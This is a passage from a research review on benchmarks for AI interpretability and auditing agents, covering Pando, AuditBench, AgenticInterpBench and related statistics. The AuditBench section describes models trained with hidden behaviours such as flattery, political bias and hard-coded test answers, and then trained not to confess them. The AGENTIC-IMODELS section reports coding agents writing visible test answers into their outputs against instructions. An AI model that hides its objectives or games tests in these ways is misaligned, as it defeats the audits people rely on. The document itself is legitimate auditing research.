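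The baseline in the first row could be stronger. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that uses no language model and no access to the target's internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and combines the predictions of the rest by vote. It scored 77.1 per cent on models without explanations, 76.3 on those with truthful explanations and 78.5 on those with false ones. These scores are about as good as the gradient tool's and, in the last case, almost as good as RelP's. The program has an unfair advantage because it is built to consider only trees, and the rule is a tree. Even so, GPT-5.1 evidently didn't use all the information in the examples, and a developer who compared RelP only with GPT-5.1 would overestimate how much accuracy depends on seeing the model's internals. The program's F1 of 68.0 is still well below RelP's,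 so the gradients do contain information that the examples don't.

### Why most of the tools missed the rule

To find out what the tools were detecting, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each tool assigned to the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in those scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the hidden rule used it. Only variation from the last of these helps to find the rule.

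| Tool | Which field (%) | Its value (%) | Whether the rule uses it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradients | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Autoencoder features, rare ones favoured | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A model given "black BMW" represents the colour whether or not colour affects its decision. The logit lens mostly shows this representation of the input. Its scores for "color" were higher in models whose rule did not depend on colour, probably because of tendencies Gemma had before fine-tuning. A gradient estimates how the decision would change if the input changed, which is much closer to what the rule determines. RelP's scores distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields with an average AUROC of 0.90, while the autoencoder scores were no better than chance.

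Pando's design suits gradient methods unusually well. Each part of the rule corresponds to a few labelled words in the input, so a tool that scores input words can identify the answer directly. In a real model, the decisive variable might be absent from the prompt, such as an inference about who the user is. The autoencoders are also at a disadvantage, because other researchers trained them before Zhong and colleagues planted the rules through fine-tuning, so they may have no features for those rules.

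Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such a simple setting is still a warning, since real audits should be harder. That expectation is reasonable for gradients but less so for tools that this setting handicaps. Flaws in the models may also partly explain the failure. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the fine-tuning had also made the models worse at ordinary chat and their reasoning less natural.

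### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Pando's rules are precise, but they cover harmless subjects such as used cars. Other researchers plant behaviours that would matter in a deployed system. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that rate AI answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model, and three found the hidden objective. A test like this is hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't take it again.

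*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. The models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another passes off hard-coded test answers as solutions to impossible programming problems.

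Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which an AI model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The model then behaves as the documents describe when it takes the role of PRISM-4.

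At this stage, many of the models would describe their behaviour when pressed. According to a post by Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on transcripts confessed in about 9 per cent of attempts and those trained on documents in about 51 per cent. An agent could solve much of the benchmark by asking, so a second round of training taught the models not to confess. Half of them learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using only good examples, which were conversations with the confessions edited out. The other half learned through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as bad examples. In the first release, KTO cut the confession rate to about 1 per cent for models trained on transcripts and 2 per cent for those trained on documents. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession give the 56 models.

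The answer key covers only what the makers meant to plant, not everything the training changed. After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20 per cent of the transcripts they examined, and almost all the affected models had been trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, which they corrected before retraining the models and repeating all their experiments. Until then, an agent that correctly reported this behaviour would have earned no credit. An agent can still go uncredited for reporting quirks that Llama had before this training, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove.

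### What helped the AuditBench agent

The AuditBench agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always hold conversations of several turns with the target and set its system prompt (the instructions that the model receives before a conversation). In most configurations it also has one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens of its own, it has to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an LLM judge decides whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

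| Tool added to chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target receives the beginning of a text without chat formatting and continues it. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. These tools did not help when the agent had to write its own inputs, but they helped a great deal when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once, ran them and gave the agent the results.

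User sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of a conversation, exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The target repeatedly wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while no white-box tool helped.

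Text completion leads because of its results on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after SFT and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Its overall average of 58.0 per cent implies a success rate of about 31 per cent on models trained on transcripts. The gap probably arises because a model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4 will write another when given an opening line. Text completion is therefore an effective way to find out what a model organism's makers trained it on. It may be of little use on a deployed model if nobody wrote reports about its unwanted behaviours, and selecting agents by their AuditBench scores would favour those that rely on it.

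White-box tools helped on only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but made almost no difference on those trained on transcripts and then with SFT. After KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best of these tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and steering towards the activations seen when a prefill elicits a confession. The models trained on transcripts and then with KTO were the hardest, and no tool of any kind raised success on them by more than 2.1 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) likewise found that how easily interpretability tools expose a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training recipe. In audits by Wang and colleagues, it also depended on which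 bias they had planted.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Running a full agent for every change to a tool is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on fixed inputs and had a judge check whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

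In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain text completion tool, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway. These habits explain much of the benefit from generated prompts, which spare the agent the work of thinking up many different inputs.

A tool can also lead the agent away from methods that were working. For models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, Petri's reports raised the agent's success from 17 of 64 runs with chat alone to 41. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, success fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that had read the reports questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering, which uses a direction associated with honest answers, hurt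 performance more. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The third difficulty is getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the autoencoder tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew the answer would recognise this as a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. Similarly, Petri's reports on a model that becomes increasingly peppy during a conversation described exactly this behaviour, but agents concluded that the model was sycophantic.

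Some of this is surely due to Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. A stronger agent would probably call its tools more often and ask better follow-up questions, but it still couldn't recover information missing from a tool's output. Missing information seems to have been the problem with the autoencoders in Pando, where underuse can't explain the result because the agent always received the output. A low score for an agent with a tool may therefore mean that the tool finds nothing or that the agent uses the tool's output poorly. A developer needs to test the tool separately to know which one to fix.

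### Scoring the agent against a black-box baseline

A developer selecting tools has to score the whole agent. Judging tools by how much evidence they produce could easily favour one that lowers the agent's score, as honesty steering did by 13 points. The developer also has to score the same agent without white-box tools, because only the difference between the two scores can be attributed to examining the model's internals.

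That difference depends on how good the baseline is. One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation but shows it only when someone brings up specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and then with SFT, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with 8 using autoencoder features and 14 using activation oracles, which are both white-box tools. But it found it in 15 runs using either of two black-box tools, prefilling and text completion with generated prompts, so the white-box tools gave no improvement over the best black-box agent.

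The two agents also need equal access to the target. AuditBench limits how much the agent writes but not how much its tools return, so an agent with generated prompts can see 100 of the target's answers by making one short request. Part of the rise from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent may reflect how many answers the agent saw. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that AuditBench can't isolate what white-box tools contribute, because it doesn't limit black-box queries or control what the models say about themselves. It does address the more practical question of whether a tool is worth giving to an agent that can already talk to the model.

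The right score therefore depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants to find hidden behaviour by any available means can reasonably select agents on their total success rate. One who wants agents that are good at interpretability should reward only the gain over a strong black-box baseline, on models where that baseline often fails. Otherwise, the selected agents may never examine a model's internals.

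At present, such gains are small, so they provide little basis for selection. Pando's best white-box tool added about 5 points on models without explanations, and an automated search over agent designs improved on that only slightly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on behaviours nobody had planted. Three tools that read activations gave an agent no advantage over reading the transcript.

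## How reliably scores rank agents

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues reported that HyVE chose the right role label for 79 per cent of AgenticInterpBench's 163 components with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about five components. A slightly different set of circuits could easily have put Gemini first, so a developer choosing between the two needs to know how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.

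### Sampling error on AgenticInterpBench

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. An agent's skill is its average score over that larger set, and the test only estimates it. If every answer is right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, and that of the difference between two agents, are

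$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

For the role labels, this gives standard errors of 0.032 for Claude's score, 0.033 for Gemini's and 0.046 for the difference between them. Claude scores 0.03 higher, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.06 in Gemini's favour to 0.12 in Claude's.

A developer can also turn the calculation round and ask how many components it would take to detect a real difference of $\delta$. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, automates this step, as its documentation in *evalci* (2026) describes. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, the number is

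$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.348}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

That is more than 18 times as many components as the benchmark has, and it assumes that the components are independent.

Larger gaps are easier to detect. The table applies the same formula to each agent's 84 task descriptions. A gap more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

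| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, role labels | 3 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini and Claude, task descriptions | 8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, task descriptions | 12 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.4, task descriptions | 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3-Coder, task descriptions | 38 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

Gemini, which scored 83 per cent, does seem to describe these tasks better than GPT-5.4, which scored 63 per cent. Claude scored between them, and we can't tell from the data whether it differs from either.

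Running the agents again helps less than one might expect. If each agent answers every question $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where $x$ is the agent's expected score on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its score on that question from run to run. Repetition shrinks only the second term. Khan and colleagues ran each agent three times on 31 of the circuits, and the label accuracies of Claude, Gemini and Qwen-3-Coder varied by only about one point between runs. But Qwen averaged 75 per cent on these circuits, compared with 67 per cent on the full benchmark, which brought it within a point of Gemini. The choice of circuits affected its score far more than rerunning it did.

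### Paired tests, clusters and many agents

All the agents explain the same circuits, so a developer can compare them component by component. Miller recommends this because agents tend to find the same questions hard, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' scores. At $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error for Claude and Gemini falls from 4.6 points to 3.3, and the number of components needed falls from 3,000 to about 1,500.

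When answers are either right or wrong, the only components that help show which of two agents is better are those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 25 such components, and Claude is right on 15 of them and Gemini on 10. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split at least that uneven 42 per cent of the time.

Clustering works in the other direction. An agent that misunderstands a circuit will probably mislabel several of its components, so ten components from one circuit provide less evidence than ten from different circuits. Miller's correction adds up how scores vary together within each cluster $c$:

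$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar s)(s_{j,c} - \bar s)}$$

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error. The correction should matter less on AgenticInterpBench, which has about two components per circuit. If scores within a circuit had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow by roughly a fifth.

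The circuits also resemble one another. Tan, Maynard and colleagues found many repeats in InterpBench and, even after adding models of their own, had only 23 unrelated groups. Counting each group as one observation would raise the standard error of Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.4 to about 13 points, and the lead would no longer be clear. The true standard error is lower than that, since circuits with the same structure can compute different functions, but higher than if all 84 circuits were independent.

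Comparing more agents makes a false difference more likely, because each extra pair is another chance to find one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5 per cent level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19 per cent of the simulations. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4 per cent.

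Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three did after correcting for multiple comparisons, and one of those three just missed the threshold under another reasonable method. On AgenticInterpBench, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 in task descriptions remains significant after correcting for six pairwise comparisons, but Claude's 12-point lead over Qwen in role labels does not, at least with an unpaired test.

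### Testing agents against published circuits

A larger benchmark would reduce all these errors, but it wouldn't help if the reference answers were wrong or the agent already knew them. Haklay and colleagues ran into both problems in March 2026, when they tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could reproduce six published circuit analyses. The circuits ranged from eight attention heads that help GPT-2 Small form acronyms to 64 that help LLaMA-7B keep track of which object is in which box.

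The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. It experimented on each component, described its role, and then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5, acting as the judge, read each description and picked the published group description that fitted it best. The pick was correct if the experts had placed the component in that group. A separate score, which needed no judge, measured how much the agent's groups overlapped with the experts'.

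The one-shot comparison system used the same model as the agent but received only a fixed batch of results from ten prompts. Haklay and colleagues analysed every circuit three times and repeated the grouping five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total but did no better overall than the one-shot system.

The extra experiments may not have helped, but the score was also too coarse to show much of a difference. The circuits had between two and seven groups of components, so a vague description could still lead the judge to the right group. In a circuit that compares years, one group consists of four MLPs and the other of eight attention heads, so a component's type alone identifies its group.

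Some of the published answers were doubtful too. The original researchers labelled 40 heads in the box-tracking circuit "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked each head on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2 per cent. The output of five heads pointed to a wrong object most of the time.

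The label might still fairly describe what the 40 heads do together, but it is a poor answer key for individual heads. The key also lists one head under three roles, while the judge had to choose a single description.

### Memory or evidence

Another problem was that Claude had memorized one of the answers. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude only the name of GPT-2's IOI circuit and one example sentence, with no tools. It correctly placed all 16 heads in five of the circuit's six groups and added only two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced the circuit from memory, but less accurately.

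This was hard to notice from the agent's reports because they mostly avoided the published terms and still contained mistakes. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it knew of no published result, but it guessed a mechanism close to the real one. Only a few kinds of mechanism are plausible for such a task, so a well-informed guess can earn points even without memorisation.

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed them with the real ones:

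$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

The results are genuine at $\alpha = 0$ and pure noise at $\alpha = 1$. An agent that recited the circuit would score the same at every level. Both systems' scores barely changed up to about $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell sharply, so both must have relied on the evidence to some extent.

Either memory or a signal that survives the noise could explain the flat stretch. Suppose a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the right name. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent would see 36 per cent on that name and 54 per cent on a random word. One such result would be misleading. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the random word changes while the name keeps its share, and ten prompts are probably enough to reveal the pattern.

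The fall in scores at high noise doesn't rule out reliance on memory either. An agent could recall the right hypothesis, look for support in its results, and abandon it when noise makes those results meaningless. Such an agent would pass the noise test and still do badly on a circuit that nobody has published.

### Scoring groups of heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the query and key weights (QK), which determine where a head attends, and separately the output and value weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is

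$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac12 (D_{QK} + D_{OV})$$

where each $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which is zero if nothing changes. A head's silhouette score then shows how well it fits its group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.33. Random groupings score below zero, because the nearest of several random groups is usually a little closer than the head's own group.

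The table gives the average scores for five circuits. The last column is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the systems' groupings, one by swap score and one by agreement with the experts.

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
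| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

A τ of 0.74 means that the two rankings order about 87 per cent of pairs the same way. At 0.03, they agree about as often as they would by chance. In four of the five circuits, the score evidently reflects something the experts also saw, and it could help a researcher choose the best of several runs.

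The agent leads on two circuits and the one-shot system on three, but on most circuits the scores vary between runs by more than the systems' averages differ, so they don't settle which system is better. The scores also can't show who is right when an agent and the experts disagree. The best groupings for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' own, which could mean that the systems improved on the published analysis or that the score is noisy. Finally, the score covers only the grouping, so an agent could run the swaps itself, group the heads by distance, and score well without knowing what any head does.

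### Ten agents and twenty concepts

SAEScientist-Bench provides a wider comparison. Agents search a sparse autoencoder for the feature that best represents a concept. In September 2026, Tan, He and colleagues reported results for ten agents on 20 tasks, covering 17 concepts such as cats, Latin and tax filing. Each agent did every task three times. The overall score is the average of three parts, and the ± column gives its standard deviation across the three runs.

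| Agent | Overall | ± | Prominence | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 1.9 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 0.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 2.2 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 1.0 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 5.4 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 0.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 0.9 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
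| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 2.8 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 2.6 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

Newer models have since come out, but there seem to be no published scores for them on this benchmark or on AgenticInterpBench.

The best overall score, 65.82, is well below the expert reference's 85.56, but the reference has some advantages. Its prominence score is 100 by definition, and for most concepts Tan, He and colleagues checked the expert features on the texts they later used for scoring, which agents never saw.

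Each part has a different leader: Claude Opus 5 in prominence, Kimi K3 in separation and Grok 4.6 in steering. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each part gets. Prominence is

$$100 \times \frac{2\, r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

where $r$ is a feature's average position when all 131,072 features are sorted by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature with an average position of 643, compared with 13 for the expert's, so it scored 4 out of 100. Yet the feature separated Portuguese from other texts perfectly, and it steered the model slightly better than the expert's did (88.8 to 85.0). Without the prominence score, Sol would rise from seventh place to fifth, and its distance from the leader would shrink from 8.5 points to 1.5.

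The ranking also depends on the mix of concepts. On the eight tasks the benchmark classes as professional, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 5 82.7 to 73.4. On the four it classes as specialised reports, Opus 5 won 71.5 to 53.1. Opus 5 would rank first overall if the benchmark's four categories had equal weight.

The standard deviations in the table don't include this source of error, since they come from repeating the same 20 tasks. They also don't show how much the agents' answers changed between runs. Depending on the agent, all three runs picked the same feature in only 20 to 55 per cent of tasks. The benchmark also ranks combinations of model and software, since Sol and Luna ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while the other models ran in Cursor.

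### Interpretability skill or general ability

Tan, He and colleagues also compared their ranking with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model capability, and found a rank correlation of 0.80. This rests on just four models. Both rankings put Claude Opus 5 first and Grok 4.6 second, but they disagree on the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With $d$ as the difference between a model's two positions,

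$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Four of the 24 possible orderings of four models give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would do that well one time in six. Kimi K3, the overall leader, wasn't among the four models tested. For individual parts of the score, the correlation was 1.0 for separation and 0.4 for both prominence and steering, but these differences mean very little with only four models.

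General ability probably still matters a great deal, because an interpretability agent has to write working code, keep track of a long investigation and read numbers correctly. GPT-5.4 probably lost points on AgenticInterpBench through programming errors, which would have hurt it in any technical job. General ability doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score of the four, but in one Portuguese run it submitted a feature that responded more strongly to its English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). It scored 13.9 overall on that task.

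If a benchmark mostly measures general ability, it adds little to a general index for a developer choosing an agent's language model. This is less of a problem when the developer compares two agent designs that use the same language model, since the model's ability is then the same for both. Such comparisons have so far found small or mixed differences. Haklay and colleagues' agent tied with the one-shot system. HyVE and Claude Code, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, described tasks equally well, but HyVE explained components better.

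A control task could help separate interpretability skill from general research skill. Developers could give the same agents a similar investigation that involves code and experiments but no neural network, then see which agents do better on interpretability than their control scores predict. Pando's black-box baselines serve a similar purpose for tools. The comparison would need far more than four models. Until someone runs it, a high score on SAEScientist-Bench is best read as a mixture of interpretability and general research skill.

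### How large a gap has to be

The formulas also give the smallest gaps that a benchmark can reliably detect. The figures below are for AgenticInterpBench and assume accuracies in the 70s, an 80 per cent chance of detection, independent items and a comparison of only one pair of agents.

| Measure | Separate samples | Paired, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 task descriptions | 19 points | 13 points |
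| 163 role labels | 13 points | 9 points |

This is enough to identify an agent that hardly works, such as HyVE on Qwen-3-Coder, and to separate the best of the three stronger agents from the worst on task descriptions. On SAEScientist-Bench, if two agents' scores each vary by about 2 points between runs, a gap of roughly 5 points is needed to rule out luck on those 20 tasks. The top five agents are within 3.3 points of one another, so their order means little, but the top three are clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

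Developers improving an agent usually care about smaller gaps than these. When Khan and colleagues removed the causal tests from HyVE, GPT-5.4's accuracy on task descriptions fell from 63 to 60 per cent. Detecting a real difference of that size with a paired test would take about 2,000 circuits at a correlation of 0.5, and more than 800 at 0.8. With 84 circuits, the task score can't reliably show whether an agent benefits from testing its hypotheses.

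## Optimising and training agents on the score

A developer improving an agent makes dozens of comparisons like the one between HyVE with and without causal tests, and keeps the winner each time. Picking the top score of many favours versions that scored well by luck, even if each score is fair.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a developer tests $n$ equally good versions of an agent, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of $\sigma$. On average, the winner's score overstates its skill by

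$$\text{false gain} = \sigma \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)]$$

where each $Z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With 2 versions and a standard error of 2 points, the false gain is 1.1 points. With 78 versions, the expected maximum is about 2.4, so the winner looks 4.8 points better than it is.

All the versions usually face the same test items, which makes their errors similar. If the items happen to be easy, every score rises and the order stays the same. When the errors of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the winner's false lead over the others is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For 78 versions, this lead falls to 3.4 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.5 points at 0.9.

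Usually some versions really are better. If their true skills have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the errors are independent, the real part of the winner's lead is on average

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the highest-scoring of 78 versions would appear to be 5.4 points above average but would really be 1.1 points above. That is still an improvement, and the developer can estimate its size by testing that version on new items.

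A larger test reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the scoring. If an agent can earn points by a trick, it earns them on every item, so adding items only measures its undeserved advantage more precisely. The flaw may do little harm when a developer ranks five existing agents, because nobody built them to exploit it. Searching over agent designs or training an agent on the score is much more likely to find the trick, because a search tries many designs and training reinforces whatever earns points.

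### Pando's automated search

Zhong and colleagues ran a search of this kind on Pando, where an agent sees ten of a model's decisions and has to predict others. Claude Code wrote 78 variants of an interpretability agent in about 25.5 hours, for about $600. It could test a variant on 4 models in about four minutes, or on 40 in about 35 minutes. During development, it used only car-buying models that gave no explanations. People sent it 22 messages, but none suggested a method.

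The starting agent combined gradients with prefilling and scored 78.0 per cent. Switching to RelP, the best existing tool, added 0.8 points within five minutes. Later improvements were about as small. Showing how each field's values differed between "yes" and "no" decisions added 0.7 points, and a two-line prompt change called "start simple" added 0.6. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other attempts. The table compares the final agent with RelP.

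| Target models | RelP (%) | Final agent (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car buying, no explanations | 80.7 | 82.7 | 2.0 |
| Other scenarios, no explanations | 79.2 | 80.6 | 1.4 |
| False explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 0.8 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of 2 to 4 points, so these gains could mostly be noise. They get smaller as the models become less like those used in the search. This would happen if part of the gain was luck or overfitting, but the three gains are too close together to confirm this. The final agent improved more clearly at naming the fields that matter, with F1 gains of 4.9, 3.0 and 1.9 points.

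Claude Code tried autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states, but the search found no new source of information about the models. The improvements came from RelP and from better use of what the agent already had. Some of these improvements may have little to do with interpretability. "Start simple" is good advice on a benchmark where a quarter of the models follow a one-question rule. Another improvement, a program that proposes one-field rules and searches for the best threshold, suits decision trees. The other scenarios use the same kind of tree, so good results there don't show that the agent would cope with a different kind of rule.

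Zhong and colleagues suggest that larger gains may require substantially new methods. Their search doesn't show whether Pando's score is hard to game, because the score would have improved whether an agent exploited patterns in the benchmark or interpreted models better.

### Coding agents that recited the answers

In a related experiment, some agents did exploit the score. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had Claude Code and Codex invent statistical models for tables of data. Each model had to predict well and print a description of itself. A language model read only the description and answered questions such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input. The interpretability score was the share of correct answers. These are small regression models, not neural networks under investigation, but the experiment shows what can happen when agents optimise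 an interpretability score for dozens of rounds.

Singh and colleagues let the coding agents see 43 of the tests and kept another 157 hidden. Nine runs produced 467 models, many of them real improvements. One called HingeEBM predicted nearly as well as the best existing method and passed 71 per cent of the hidden tests, compared with 17 per cent for that method. But some models did much worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Singh and colleagues often found answers to the visible tests written into these models' descriptions, although the prompt had told the agents not to do this. The clearest cases came from Codex at its highest effort setting.

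Without the suspicious models, visible and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.65. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement because it leaves out the models whose two scores disagreed most.

The description can also differ from the model, which is a less obvious problem. HingeEBM prints a simple equation but makes its predictions with a more complicated function. The equation can be accurate enough to pass the tests and still mislead a reader who takes it for the whole model. Even so, giving four data-analysis agents access to the new models raised the quality of their analyses, as graded by GPT-4o against expert work, by between 8 and 73 per cent.

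### Learning to find circuits by reinforcement

Pando's search and *AGENTIC-IMODELS* changed code and prompts without changing the weights of the language models involved. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trained an agent's weights, using reinforcement learning to teach a small neural network to locate circuits in GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between components, too many for the agent to choose from. So Khadka ranked them with EAP-IG, the gradient method that did well on MIB, and gave the agent the top 3,000. For each connection, the agent sees its rank and score, the layers and types of the components it joins, and whether it is still present. It also sees how faithful the remaining circuit is. At each step, the agent can stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, or cut all the connections leaving one component, but it can't restore any it has cut.

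The reward is the change in this quantity:

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

Here $k$ is the number of connections left out of $K = 3{,}000$, $f$ is the faithfulness, $\tau$ is the target for faithfulness, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Suppose $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. Cutting 30 connections earns the agent 0.01. If the cut lowers faithfulness from the target to 0.005 below it, the agent loses 0.05, so the cut isn't worthwhile.

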